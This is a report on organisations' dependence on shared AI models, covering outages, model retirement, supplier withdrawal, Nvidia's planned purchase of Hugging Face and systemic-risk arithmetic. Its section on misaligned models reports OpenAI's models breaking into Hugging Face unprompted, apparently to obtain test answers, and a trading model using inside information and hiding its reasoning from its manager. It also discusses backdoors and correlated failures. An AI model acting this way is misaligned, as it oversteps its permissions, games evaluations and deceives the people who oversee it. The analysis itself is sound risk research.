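The Claude outage affected the website, the coding tools and the API that other companies' programs use. IBTimes Australia's *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports* says that Downdetector, a site that collects outage reports, received its most complaints about ChatGPT in over a year. But Pulsetic labelled the same incident "minor" and recorded at most 11 user reports an hour. Neither figure measures how many people were affected.

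It is unclear whether the three outages had a common cause. The evidence for one is strongest for Claude and Grok, which failed within minutes of each other. ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call* reports that Anthropic agreed in May to rent all the computing capacity at Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre in Memphis. After the outage SpaceXAI, which develops Grok, apologised to its "impacted compute partners" without naming them. But if Anthropic has all of Colossus 1, Grok must run on other machines, and a shared fault would have had to affect both sets. Anthropic has not said whether its infrastructure issue was in Memphis.

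The link between ChatGPT's outage and the others is more doubtful. Some people suggested that users of Claude and Grok had moved to ChatGPT and overloaded it. A rush of users could perhaps expose a routing error, but OpenAI's explanation doesn't mention a rush. The timing could also be a coincidence. If ChatGPT had a serious outage once a month, the chance of one starting in any particular three-hour period would be about 0.4%. That is low, but people notice such coincidences and forget the mornings without them.

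The overlap between the outages mattered more to customers than the cause. Someone who switched from Claude to ChatGPT at half past six would have had a little over an hour of service before ChatGPT failed too. The coding tool Cursor had problems even though it offers models from several developers, and its maker blamed Grok and Claude. A better substitute may have been the same model from a different seller. ITPro reports that Amazon's, Microsoft's and Google's clouds had no downtime that day, so companies that used Claude through one of those clouds may well have avoided the outage.

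Claude had longer but milder incidents in 2026. IsDown's *Elevated errors on Claude Opus 4.6* (2026) describes intermittent errors over 7.5 hours on 3 March, which returned after the first attempted fixes. A customer whose program retried after an error might have noticed little of this incident. Pulsetic's *Degraded performance of multiple models* (2026) reports that several Claude models had problems for just over seven hours on 5 August. These two incidents and the September outage lasted about 17.5 hours in total.

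A fault in a component shared by one provider's products can also take down several of them. OpenAI reported on its status page that a configuration update didn't match the version of an internal service in use at the time. The service could no longer fetch users' data, so sign-ins failed intermittently across ChatGPT, Codex and OpenAI's developer platform. A business using a second OpenAI model as a backup would not have been protected.

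### Retirement and silent change

A provider retires a hosted model by announcing a date after which requests to it will fail. Providers eventually retire nearly all their hosted models, because running an old one ties up chips that could run a newer one. The customer then has to choose a replacement, test it and change the model's name in the program. For a chatbot, testing is most of the work, because instructions that suited the old model may get worse answers from the new one.

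An embedding model is much harder to replace, because its lists of numbers are incompatible with another model's. Take lists of just two numbers. Suppose the old model turns a passage about eviction into (1, 0) and one about tax into (0, 1). The new model happens to use the two positions the other way round, so it turns a question about eviction into (0.1, 0.9). Multiplying the lists position by position and adding up the results gives a simple measure of similarity:

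eviction passage: 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.1

tax passage: 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9

Marlpit's tool would fetch the tax passage. Each model is perfectly consistent by itself, and the program would report no error. (If the two models' lists differed in length, the comparison would fail outright, which would at least be obvious.)

So Marlpit would have to put every stored passage through the new model. The computing might be the easy part. If its clients had 20 million passages and the new model could process 500 a second, that would take about 11 hours. Marlpit would also need the original text of each passage, enough disk space for both sets of lists during the changeover, and time to check that searches still found the right documents. The old model has to keep running until the new set is ready. If a hosted embedding model disappeared before then, Marlpit would still have the old lists but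 couldn't use them, because it would have no way to turn a new question into a list comparable with them.

A provider can also alter a model without retiring it. Some names for hosted models refer to whichever version is current, so the model behind the name can change suddenly. Customers can prevent this by requesting an exact version, where the provider offers one, but only until that version is retired. The provider can still change its filters or the software that runs the model, and either change can affect the answers even if the weights stay the same. Customers can detect such a change only by regularly asking the same test questions and comparing the results. A company that runs a fixed copy on its own machines controls the model version, the filters and the software.

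### When a supplier drops a customer

OpenAI's break with Cursor is an unusually well-documented case of a supplier withdrawing its models. SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor's parent company, Anysphere, on 14 August 2026. Two weeks later, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it would wind down its contract to supply Cursor, with a proposed cut-off on 12 November. This gave Cursor 76 days' notice, the most the contract provided for. Cursor would not get any models OpenAI released in the meantime.

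OpenAI's stated reason was distrust of the new owner. It accused Elon Musk's companies of breaking earlier contracts and cited Musk's admission under oath that xAI, now part of SpaceX, had violated OpenAI's terms. The contract also gave OpenAI a limited time to cancel after a change of control, so it had to decide soon. Nothing had gone wrong with the models, and OpenAI had supplied Cursor for nearly four years. The two sides were competitors by then, which probably contributed to the decision.

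The immediate damage looked small. Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, said OpenAI's models accounted for about 5% of user traffic, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*. Developers could still use the models in Cursor through their own OpenAI accounts or through Microsoft's or Amazon's cloud, because OpenAI was ending only its contract with Cursor. Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* adds that Anthropic promised more computing capacity for Claude in Cursor.

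A product that sent 95% of its requests to OpenAI would have had the same 76 days to replace almost everything. The loss was also larger for Cursor than 5% suggests. On 3 September, six days after OpenAI's announcement, Claude and Grok both had outages, and Cursor blamed them for its own problems that day. Without a direct OpenAI connection, Cursor would have one fewer alternative the next time both failed at once.

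A government can force a withdrawal that neither the supplier nor the customer wants. It might forbid a company to serve a certain country, or bar public bodies and their contractors from using a certain model. A hosted service can comply within hours by refusing requests from the affected accounts. Removing an open-weight model from a hub only prevents new downloads. Existing copies still work, although using them may have become illegal, in which case a large company would probably stop. Nvidia has warned investors that government restrictions "may negatively impact our business and the Hugging Face platform", according to TechRadar's *'The planets aligned'*. Limits on Chinese models would be especially disruptive to Hugging Face, since most new derivatives of leading language models are now based on Qwen.

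### A refusal during an emergency

A hosted model can be running normally and still be unavailable for a particular task. When Hugging Face investigated the July 2026 intrusion, it wanted to use language models to analyze a log of more than 17,000 actions, which meant sending them many real attack commands and pieces of malicious code. It first tried leading hosted models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests. A filter that checks only the text has little basis for distinguishing an attacker from someone responding to an attack.

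Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines. This also kept the attacker's data, and the stolen credentials mentioned in it, inside the company. Hugging Face doesn't name the providers that refused or say how much time it lost. It recommends that other organisations choose and test such a model before an emergency, and adds that the episode isn't an argument against safety measures on hosted models.

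Hugging Face could switch quickly because it had suitable hardware and its engineers work with open-weight models every day. Few victims of an intrusion have both advantages. One commenter on the disclosure asked whether a small organisation would need a server with eight high-end chips to do the same, and another replied that four much smaller machines would be enough. Even if that is right, a company would need to have them ready before an intrusion.

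A filter stops only certain requests, so the provider's status page would not report a problem as it would for an outage that affected every customer. A filter also affects many defenders in the same way. If a single piece of malware hit a thousand companies whose security teams all relied on a few hosted models with similar filters, those teams might all find out on the same day that the filters blocked their requests. Providers could make exceptions for customers they have checked, but a company would have to arrange that in advance.

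### Nvidia's agreement to buy Hugging Face

The largest change of owner in this field is still pending. On 3 September 2026, Nvidia announced that it had agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion, and it expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027. About $11.9 billion would go to shareholders, according to Fox Business' *Nvidia to buy AI platform Hugging Face for nearly $13B*. TechRadar describes the other $1 billion or so as shares to retain staff.

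The deal was a surprising turn for Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue. He refused a $500 million investment from Nvidia in 2025 and has called the concentration of power the biggest risk in AI, according to *It's Official* (Lilly, 2026). DW reports that Delangue now says the goal is to run an independent, neutral platform within Nvidia.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang (2026), promised in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* that the hub would stay open to models from every developer, keep supporting rival chips and clouds, and not require Nvidia's chips to build on it or run its models. noze's *NVIDIA acquires Hugging Face* objects that these promises appear in a blog post. It also points out that Hugging Face's download library has the hub's address built in as the default, so programs connect to it unless somebody changes the setting.

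Nvidia could keep all those promises and still favour its own chips and models. The Indian Express' *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion* (2026) reports that commenters on social media worry that models from the hub might come to run fastest on Nvidia's chips. It also suggests that rival chipmakers, which use Hugging Face to test and tune their products, may be less willing to rely on a competitor's platform. If they put less work into it, support for their chips would get worse even if Nvidia withdrew nothing. Nvidia would also have a stake in which models succeed, since it has published more than 500 on the hub and is, according to Huang, the largest contributor there.

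The purchase would also combine parts of the supply chain that are now separate. Nvidia, which already leads in AI chips, would gain the main public hub, Transformers and the download library. A company that chose its model, hub, loading software and chips separately could then depend on Nvidia for three of them, or for all four if the model was also Nvidia's.

There is a reasonable case for the deal. Huang says Nvidia can improve the hub's reliability and safety, and the July intrusion suggests that it would benefit from such help. Ossowski (2026), in *Could NVIDIA's purchase of Hugging Face boost the EU's AI sovereignty?*, argues that open models let European governments and small firms run AI on their own machines and rely less on large foreign companies. But open models offer this benefit whoever owns the hub, so the argument supports open models more than it supports selling the hub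 to the world's most valuable company.

NDTV's *US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*, a Reuters report from October, cites two people familiar with the matter, who said that Justice Department officials had asked whether the purchase would let Nvidia capture a fundamental distribution point for AI. The questions coincide with a longer investigation of Nvidia's conduct, including its purchase in December 2025 of SchedMD, a company whose open-source software helps to run supercomputers. That deal raised similar fears about access, and Nvidia made similar promises. The department may take no action. Ossowski expects scrutiny in Paris and Brussels as well, partly because half of Hugging Face's employees work in Paris. MLex's *Nvidia's Hugging Face openness pledge identifies US, EU antitrust fault line* predicts that the promise of neutrality will be the central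 issue in both the American and European reviews. Nvidia made that promise in a blog post, and it would be harder to abandon if regulators made it a condition of approval.

### What a customer keeps

Marlpit's two downloaded models and its hosted one would fare very differently in most of these situations.

| What happens | Downloaded models | Hosted model |
|---|---|---|
| The developer retires the model | They keep working, without further fixes | It stops on the announced date |
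| The supplier drops the customer | Existing copies keep working | It stops when the notice runs out, unless another seller has it |
| The provider alters the model or its filters | No effect on a pinned copy | Answers may change without warning |
| The hub goes down | Running servers continue, but new ones with empty caches can't start | No effect |
| The cloud region fails | New machines can't start, and running ones may lose their connections | It may stop |
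| A new owner changes the terms | Existing copies keep working, but new downloads may come with conditions | The new terms apply as soon as the contract allows |

Downloadable weights protect a company only if it keeps its own copy. A program that downloads its model for each new server is nearly as exposed to a deletion as a customer of a hosted model. The company also needs machines that can run the model, which is easy to arrange for a compact embedding model but expensive for the largest chatbots. If it rents those machines, they fail when the cloud provider does, even if the company holds the weights.

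Marlpit's embedding model is the hardest of the three to replace, because of the reprocessing, but it is small enough that keeping a spare copy costs almost nothing. The hosted chatbot is the only one Marlpit can't copy. If it disappeared, Marlpit could send the hard questions to its everyday chatbot the same afternoon and accept worse answers while it tested a replacement.

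## Whether the dependence amounts to systemic risk

A well-prepared company can survive losing a supplier, but the supplier's other customers may all stop operating at the same moment. The more companies share a supplier, the bigger these common-cause failures are. They become systemic only if the losses cause further losses across a sector or an economy. Dependence on a few cloud companies probably meets that test in finance, and dependence on a few developers of hosted models could soon meet it. The models on Hugging Face probably don't yet pose a systemic risk by themselves.

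### The arithmetic of joint failure

Suppose that 100 firms each rely on one supplier, that each supplier has a 1% chance of failing in any given year, and that suppliers fail independently. When a supplier fails, all its customers stop. On average one firm stops per year, however many suppliers there are, but the bad years are very different:

| | 100 suppliers with one firm each | Five suppliers with 20 firms each | One supplier with 100 firms |
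|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of firms that stop in a year | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that at least one firm stops | 63% | 4.9% | 1% |
| Chance that ten or more stop | About 1 in 13 million | 4.9% | 1% |
| Chance that 50 or more stop | Practically zero | About 1 in 100,000 | 1% |

The chance that at least one of the five suppliers fails is 1 − 0.99⁵, or 4.9%, and each failure stops 20 firms. With 100 separate suppliers, ten would have to fail in the same year, and even then they might fail in different months.

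Which market looks worst depends on the size of the disaster. A year in which ten or more firms stop is about five times as likely with five suppliers as with one. But only the market with a single supplier has a realistic chance of 50 firms stopping, and a failure there stops all 100.

The HHI is directly related to this spread. If there are N firms and each supplier has a yearly chance p of failing, the standard deviation of the number of firms that stop, which measures how widely that number varies, is:

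√(p(1 − p) × N² × HHI)

The variation is 1.0 for 100 suppliers (HHI 0.01), 4.4 for five (HHI 0.2) and 9.9 for one (HHI 1). Concentration increases the variation without changing the average.

The variation matters only if firms stopping together do more harm than the same number stopping separately. If harm is proportional to the number of firms stopped, all three markets have the same expected harm. But a stopped firm's customers may be unable to switch to a rival if its rivals have stopped too. Suppose harm grows with the square of the number of firms stopped at once, so that one firm stopping does 1 unit of harm and ten stopping together do 100. The expected harm per year is then about 2 units with 100 suppliers, 21 with five and 100 with one.

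Suppliers that look separate may also depend on the same supplier. Suppose all 100 run on the same cloud, which has a 0.1% chance of failing in a year, and each has a 0.9% chance of failing for its own reasons. Each supplier still has about a 1% chance of failing in a year, but the chance that ten or more fail rises from about 1 in 13 million to about 1 in 1,000, almost all of it due to the cloud.

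### What extra suppliers do for one firm

A single firm can reduce its risk of an outage by adding interchangeable suppliers. If it uses three chatbots that are each down 1% of the time, and their outages are independent, all three are down at once 0.0001% of the time, or about half a minute a year.

A service that can run on any one of three chatbots is less likely to go down, but it may also be easier to attack, because one compromised chatbot may be enough to let the attacker in. Suppose an attacker has a 1% chance each year of compromising any given chatbot, for example by hiding code in its files. The chance of compromising at least one of the three in a year is then 3.0%.

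The extra risk a firm takes on by using three models instead of one depends on the attack and on how the firm uses the models. If one model's files contain code that steals passwords, the other two models can't prevent the damage. If the attacker has only altered one model's answers, the firm might notice that they differ from the other two models' answers. A downloaded spare model adds hardly any risk until the firm loads it.

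Marlpit has about ten suppliers, counting the library programmers, and most of them do different jobs. If each had a 1% chance of being compromised by an attacker in a given year, the chance of at least one compromise that year would be 9.6%. The risk of an outage adds up similarly, because the tool would stop working if almost any one of them failed. Only its two chatbots can stand in for each other, so having many suppliers adds to Marlpit's security risk but gives it little protection when one fails.

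### The conditions for systemic harm

A supplier's failure can do systemic harm if four conditions hold. Many organisations use the supplier, they use it for critical functions, they can't replace it quickly, and their failure harms others who don't use it. The evidence differs between the parts of the supply chain:

| Condition | Large clouds | Developers of hosted models | Models on Hugging Face |
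|---|---|---|---|
| Wide use | Yes | Yes in finance, less so elsewhere | Only for a few small models and model families |
| Critical functions | Yes | Limited so far, but growing | Little evidence either way |
| Slow substitution | Yes | Varies from minutes to months | Mostly for embedding models, or where nobody kept a copy |
| Harm beyond users | Plausible | Plausible, with few real tests | Probably small at present |

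Wide use is the easiest condition to check, but firms can use AI without depending on it. Around 70% of euro area firms used AI to some degree in 2025, but only 7% described their use as significant, according to Cyprus Mail's *Euro area firms embrace AI but deep adoption still limited* (2026), which summarises a European Central Bank (ECB) survey of about 6,000 firms. If one developer supplied half of that 7%, and every lighter user could manage without AI for a few days, the developer's failure would seriously disrupt about 3.5% of firms. That is a lot of companies, but the disruption would probably not halt an economy unless they included its banks or power stations.

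Banks are much heavier users than most firms. Nearly nine in ten of the large euro area banks under the ECB's direct supervision use generative AI, according to *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks*, a Brussels Times report on a speech by the ECB's president, Christine Lagarde. The three largest cloud providers accounted for 79% of the cloud relationships that British financial firms reported in 2026, so the first condition clearly holds for cloud services in finance.

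There is much less evidence on critical functions. In October 2025, the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators internationally, published *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector*. The report found that financial institutions were adopting generative AI cautiously and apparently making limited use of it for critical functions. Lagarde has cited a 2026 survey in which 5% of asset managers gave AI autonomous or semi-autonomous authority over investment recommendations or trades. Eastern Eye, a British newspaper, reports that insurers use AI to process claims and banks use it to assess borrowers. If these systems failed, payouts and loans would be delayed, which is serious but much less urgent than a payment system failure.

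How quickly a customer can switch depends on the product and on how many other customers want to switch. Marlpit's quick switch to another chatbot might not work if everyone tried it at once. Suppose three developers of equal size each use 80% of their computing capacity, and one fails. The other two have spare capacity equal to 40% of one developer's machines, but the failed developer's customers need 80%. Half of that demand would go unmet, even if every customer had tested a backup.

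In June 2026, Europe had a test of whether users could replace AI models they had lost. According to The Brussels Times' report of Lagarde's speech, an American export-control directive on two advanced models led their provider to suspend access, which cut Europe off abruptly. The general-use model came back some weeks later, but access to the other remained limited to organisations the US government had vetted. The episode shows that a government order can remove a model from a whole continent at once. It doesn't appear to have stopped any essential service in Europe, but both models were new, so few European firms can have come to depend on them.

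The last condition, harm beyond the users, has the weakest evidence. The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), an EU body that monitors threats to the whole financial system, describes how such harm might spread in *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026). An incident could travel through payment, clearing and settlement systems, which have few substitutes. It could also damage trust. A customer who can't log in for three days may not know whether the bank has a technical fault or has run out of money, and may move savings elsewhere once service returns. If enough customers do this, the withdrawals will cause the bank financial problems.

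The ESRB also says that most cyber incidents in finance have so far affected individual institutions without impairing the wider system. Amazon's outage in October 2025 didn't cause a financial crisis either. But the EU's banking, insurance and securities authorities warned in August that AI-related disruption could reach the wider economy if it lasted several days or hit many institutions at once, according to Cyprus Mail's *EU watchdogs urge tougher AI cyber risk controls for financial sector* (2026).

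Shared models might also spread harm by making investors behave alike, though the evidence is mixed. Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, in *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, simulated investors deciding whether to withdraw money from a fund. Investors controlled by a simple trial-and-error learning algorithm all withdrew, even when the fund was sound. Those controlled by language models never withdrew from a sound fund, but their choices varied unpredictably when its condition was middling. So language models may be less likely to start a run than the trial-and-error algorithm, at least in a simplified game. The experiment doesn't cover a fault or backdoor that pushes every copy of a model towards the same decision.

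### What the official warnings rest on

Financial authorities have issued many warnings about dependence on a few AI suppliers. Most of these warnings combine good data on how widely firms use AI with arguments about what could go wrong. The warnings concentrate on finance because it has authorities whose job is to look for systemic risk, so fewer warnings about other sectors don't mean those sectors are safer.

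The most useful data on actual failures come from the ECB. CNA's *Outsourcing is a bigger risk than scams for euro zone banks* (2026), citing a chapter of the ECB's Financial Stability Review, reports that about a fifth of cyber incidents at euro area banks between the start of 2025 and September 2026 began at outside suppliers. Malicious acts caused a relatively small share of the major incidents, and most of those had little effect. The figures cover IT suppliers in general, so they don't show how often an AI model was to blame. They also don't show how many banks each supplier's failure affected, which is important because one failure that stops 20 banks matters far more than 20 unrelated faults that the banks deal with at different times.

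On 18 November 2026 the ECB published a paper about AI and financial stability. It draws on surveys, evidence from banks and investment funds, and emerging research, according to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026). The paper argues that institutions can share a risk even if they use the same technology for different tasks. An outage at a model's developer would affect both a bank that uses the model to assess borrowers and a fund manager that uses it to summarise research. The paper also cautions that surveys of AI use aren't directly comparable, and it calls for better data. Its evidence that banks and funds use AI is therefore much stronger than its evidence that a supplier's failure would spread between them.

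The FSB's report explains why better data are hard to get. The FSB surveyed financial authorities about how they monitor AI and received 28 responses, from 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation. Fewer than half of the respondents collected data every year, and none did so more often. Authorities also struggled with definitions, because when banks buy a model and then modify it, some report it as a third-party model and others as their own. The survey is good evidence of how little regulators could see of this dependence in early 2025, but it can't show whether the dependence was dangerous.

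In slides for a seminar in Helsinki in November 2025, Oezcan (2025), an FSB staff member, called the increase in AI adoption "not yet transformational" and noted that existing frameworks already addressed many of the vulnerabilities.

The ESRB took a much graver view in June 2026, when its governing board raised its assessment of systemic cyber risk to "severe" from "elevated" in March, according to its press release, *Frontier AI models could strain cyber resilience in the financial system* (2026). Its formal *Warning of the European Systemic Risk Board of 25 June 2026* (2026) lists concentration as one of four areas of weakness, alongside the time available to fix flaws, the abilities of defenders and the abilities of authorities.

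The ESRB is mainly worried about criminals and hostile states using AI to attack banks. An attacker could use AI to find a flaw in any widely used software, even if no bank used AI itself. The "severe" rating is therefore evidence about attacks on shared technology in general, and only partly about dependence on shared models. The analysis behind the warning acknowledges that data are limited on how the new models perform in the real world, and it gives no indication of how likely its three scenarios are. In the mildest scenario, a bank fails and several cryptocurrency firms suffer catastrophic damage, yet the ESRB doesn't count this as systemic.

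Cyprus Mail's *ECB gives eurozone banks four months to counter AI cyber threats* (2026) reports that the ESRB also sees a danger of runs on companies or countries that people think are less secure. This argument is based on how depositors have behaved in other crises, and no known AI failure has caused such a run.

According to Eastern Eye, the credit-rating agency Moody's uses the term "systemic dependency" for the risk that an outage at one large AI or cloud provider spreads across customers and sectors. Moody's reasons that firms used to have different suppliers for different systems, but may now build many systems on the same few models. It adds that a few dominant suppliers could raise prices. Moody's also lists factors that limit the danger: banks are experienced at negotiating technology contracts, keep control of their own data, and could use open models or several providers.

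Some of these arguments were made before there was evidence for them. In May 2024, the ECB article *The rise of artificial intelligence*, by Leitner, Singh and colleagues, warned that operational risk might increase if financial firms used new AI tools widely and suppliers were concentrated. Both conditions have since largely been met in finance. VoxEU's *How AI can undermine financial stability* gives a reason to expect further concentration. Computing power, skilled staff and data are all scarce, and a company with more of one can more easily get the others.

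Outside finance, the best-known statement of the risk is in the first *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which about 100 experts wrote under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. It argues that if critical sectors rely on a few general-purpose AI systems, a flaw in one could cause failures in many places at once. This is a sound description of common-cause failure, but it doesn't establish how likely such a flaw is or how far the harm would spread.

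### The security case for a few large platforms

Concentration also makes some failures less likely. The arithmetic above used the same 1% chance of failure for every supplier, but a large platform can afford protection that a small one can't. A team that watches for intruders day and night costs about the same whether it protects a thousand models or a million. The ESRB makes a similar point about banks, noting that some security costs are fixed and so weigh most heavily on small institutions. If Hugging Face split into 100 small hubs, few could pay for a proper security team, and an attacker could look for the weakest one.

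According to CNA, the ECB said that outsourcing to the largest suppliers could make banks more resilient, because these suppliers often have privileged access to the AI models that are best at cybersecurity and know how to use them. This advantage could be considerable now that attackers use AI too.

A central platform can also protect all its users at once. In November 2026, Hugging Face disabled an AI agent's malicious repositories the same day. With 100 separate hubs, each would have had to discover the problem or hear about it from the others. Google's daily scan for abandoned publisher names protects every customer of its catalogue.

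Repairs work best when the provider controls the running copy. A developer can correct a hosted model for all its customers in an afternoon. For downloaded software, such as the Diffusers library, the provider can only publish a fix, which users must then install. Publishing the fix also helps attackers, who can compare the old and new code to find the flaw. The ESRB says that current AI models can do this and produce a working attack in well under a day. A published fix protects users who install it immediately but may expose those who wait a week. Hosted services therefore have a security advantage over downloaded software, despite their other drawbacks.

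How much safer a large platform must be than the smaller suppliers it replaces depends on how quickly harm grows with the number of firms that stop. Suppose it replaces five suppliers, each with a 1% yearly chance of failing. If harm is proportional to the number of firms that stop, the single supplier is the better choice when its own chance of failing is below 1%. If harm grows with the square of that number, its chance must be below about 0.2%, making it five times as safe as each of the five. Under the same assumption, it would have to be 50 times as safe to be a better choice than 100 separate suppliers.

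A large cloud could well be 50 times as safe as a server in a university department, but it is much less likely to be five times as safe as another large cloud. The argument for centralisation is therefore strong when the alternative is many small, poorly defended suppliers, but weak when the choice is between five large suppliers and one.

Large companies don't always use their advantages. The intrusion at Hugging Face lasted two and a half days even though several of the company's tools had detected it. *European regulators warned financial firms face AI cyber crisis* (Clancy, 2026) reports a call for authorities to act on big technology companies' failure to fix known software flaws properly.

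### Software monoculture and the CrowdStrike failure

Computer scientists had much the same debate about operating systems two decades ago. In *CyberInsecurity* (2003), Dan Geer and six other security specialists argued that Microsoft's dominance had made the world's computers a monoculture, so a worm that could infect one Windows machine could infect nearly all of them. A trade association that had long opposed Microsoft published the paper, but several worms had recently spread this way.

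Critics replied that diversity has drawbacks. A company with three operating systems has to maintain, configure and repair all three, and an intruder may need a flaw in only one of them. A firm with three chatbots faces the same problem. Kenneth Birman and Fred Schneider, in *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context* (2009), argued that the best defence could be a monoculture with automatic diversity. Everyone runs the same program and gets the same fixes, but each copy arranges its internal parts differently, so an attack designed for one copy fails on another. Tan and colleagues' defence for language models applies a similar idea by rearranging a base model's weights.

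The closest thing to a full-scale test of the monoculture argument happened by accident on 19 July 2024, when the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines, by Microsoft's estimate. That was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many belonged to airlines, hospitals and banks. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but machines that had already crashed often couldn't restart, and somebody had to repair them one at a time. The ESRB describes the outage as the largest operational incident in history and cites estimates of over $5 billion in costs for the Fortune 500 alone.

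The failure met the first three conditions for systemic harm. Large organisations used the software widely, on critical machines, and couldn't quickly restore or replace it. It also harmed people who didn't use the software, such as stranded passengers and patients with cancelled appointments. In air travel the losses caused further losses, because airlines had crews and aircraft in the wrong places for days. But the disruption didn't cause a banking crisis or a recession. Five billion dollars is about 0.03% of the Fortune 500's yearly revenue of roughly $19 trillion. The incident shows that a single supplier can disrupt several sectors on the same day, and that an economy can absorb a disruption of that size.

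CrowdStrike's software runs deep inside the operating system, so its failure stopped the whole machine. An AI model normally runs as an ordinary program, and if it crashes, an engineer can restart the machine and load an earlier version, so most model failures should be easier to repair. But while the CrowdStrike crashes were obvious, a model could give subtly wrong answers for months before anyone noticed. By then its mistakes might be in thousands of loan decisions or pieces of software, and reloading an old version wouldn't correct them.

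The ESRB worries that AI could also make accidents like CrowdStrike's more common. If attackers can exploit a new flaw within hours, companies have less time to test each fix before installing it. They must then choose between leaving the flaw open and installing a fix that might bring down their systems. A supplier that serves thousands of companies would make that choice for all of them.

### Many copies of one misaligned model

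Some AI safety researchers worry about a worse kind of common-cause failure, in which many copies of a model actively do harm at the same time. The cause could be a backdoor that an attacker planted, or misalignment, where training has given the model aims its developer didn't intend.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, gives an influential account of this danger in *What failure looks like* (2019). Training might produce systems that seek influence and behave well only while that helps them gain it. Because the systems would seem to work properly, people would put them in charge of more and more. Then a shock, such as a war or a serious cyberattack, might expose some of them to conditions they weren't trained for. Their failures would add to the disruption and cause other systems to fail. Christiano calls this a correlated automation failure and argues that society could eventually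 depend on these systems too heavily to recover from one.

Christiano's argument doesn't require all the systems to come from one base model, but a shared base would make a joint failure easier. Suppose 1,000 companies use copies of a model with a hidden tendency to misbehave in some rare situation. If a piece of news creates that situation for every copy on the same morning, the failures aren't independent, and the last column of the first table describes the risk better than the first column. A year of good behaviour from all the copies would give little reassurance, because they have all passed much the same test and none of them has faced the rare situation.

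There is some evidence, from separate cases, that models can break rules in pursuit of a goal, conceal what they have done, and coordinate without exchanging messages. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face without anyone telling them to, apparently to find the answers to a test. The Brussels Times reports that Lagarde cited an experiment in which a model acting as a trader used inside information and then hid its reasoning from its manager. She also mentioned research in which trading programs in a simulated market learned to collude without communicating. Of the three cases, only the intrusion happened outside a simulation.

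No known incident combines these behaviours across many companies, and several things make one less likely. A model receives different instructions, data and permissions in different products, and a chatbot that can only answer questions about legal files has few ways to do damage. Further training can weaken a hidden behaviour, though Zhan and colleagues found that a hardened backdoor may survive it. Most importantly, few organisations have yet given AI much authority over critical systems. That could change quickly, because a company that sees its competitors save money with autonomous agents has a strong reason to copy them.

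A shared base model also lets researchers look for a flaw in one place instead of investigating 1,000 unrelated models separately. But as with backdoors, their tests may never produce the rare situation that triggers it.

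## What reduces the dependence or its harm

A company can easily protect itself against some failures of a shared model, such as a later change to its files or its removal from a hub. A flaw that was in the weights from the start is much harder to deal with, and no single firm can do much about a failure that also stops its competitors. Governments have begun to supervise the largest technology suppliers, but only in finance. Neither the EU's nor Britain's list of supervised suppliers includes a company whose main business is developing AI models or running a model hub.

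### What pinning would do for Marlpit

Pinning a model to an exact version takes one line of code. Suppose the intruder at Hugging Face had uploaded altered weights for Marlpit's embedding model on Saturday 11 July, and Marlpit had restarted its machine the next day. Without a pin, the search tool would have loaded the altered weights, and its results would have got worse, perhaps only slightly.

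The damage would also have outlasted the attack. The database would have stored any documents the law firms added on the Sunday or Monday as lists of numbers produced by the altered model. After Hugging Face restored the original and Marlpit restarted again, searches would have found the older documents as before, but might have missed the new ones until somebody reprocessed them. Unless Marlpit kept a record of which model version had processed each document, it might not have known which ones to reprocess.

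A pin to any version from before that weekend would have prevented all of this. But a pin set on the Sunday would have made things worse, because Marlpit would have kept loading the altered weights after other users had got the good ones back.

If the intruder had swapped the stored file instead, a new machine would have needed a saved fingerprint as well as the pin. The pin covers only one model, so the volunteer's compressed chatbot needs its own. Marlpit can't pin the weights of a hosted model.

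The main drawback of pinning a model to a fixed version is that the user misses later corrections. This probably matters less for weights than for ordinary software, which gets security fixes far more often. Even so, pinning is rare. Yasmin and colleagues found that only 47 of the 401 open-source projects they studied (12%) specified a version of any model. Some of those 47 gave a version label instead of a commit hash. A publisher can move a label to different files, so the share with a strict pin may be even lower.

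### What software projects record about their models

Two studies have examined how programmers manage pre-trained models after building them into software. Yasmin and colleagues, whose study was published in September 2025, started with about 28,600 GitHub repositories that load such models. From those with at least 100 stars (users' bookmarks), they drew a random sample of 650, then removed tutorials, tools and the like. The code dates from February 2024, so it largely predates the current generation of AI products.

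Of the 401 remaining projects, 236 (58.9%) mentioned their models only in the source code. Another 20% listed some of their models in a configuration file or in the documentation, and 21.2% listed all of them. Among projects that used several models, 13.5% listed every model, compared with 29.5% of projects that used only one.

The other study, from April 2026, followed projects over time. Banyongrakkul, Zahedi and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Models Become Dependencies*, compared successive releases of 323 actively maintained projects, 4,988 releases in all. They counted changes to the models in each project's code and, for comparison, changes to its ordinary software libraries:

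| | Models | Libraries |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of successive releases with a change | 14.4% | 38.1% |
| Additions, as a share of all changes | 88.6% | 37.6% |
| Removals | 8.3% | 23.1% |
| Replacements of one by another | 3.1% | 0.3% |
| Updates to a new version | Not measured | 38.9% |
| Changes that the developers documented | 37.9% | 66.7%, from a sample of 420 |

The lack of a figure for version updates matters because the researchers detected a change only when a model's name appeared in the code or disappeared from it. They report that few of the projects they studied pin a version. Without a pinned version, a project can start running different weights when the publisher uploads new ones, even if its code stays the same. The 14.4% therefore measures how often developers decided to change a model, and the weights they were running may have changed more often.

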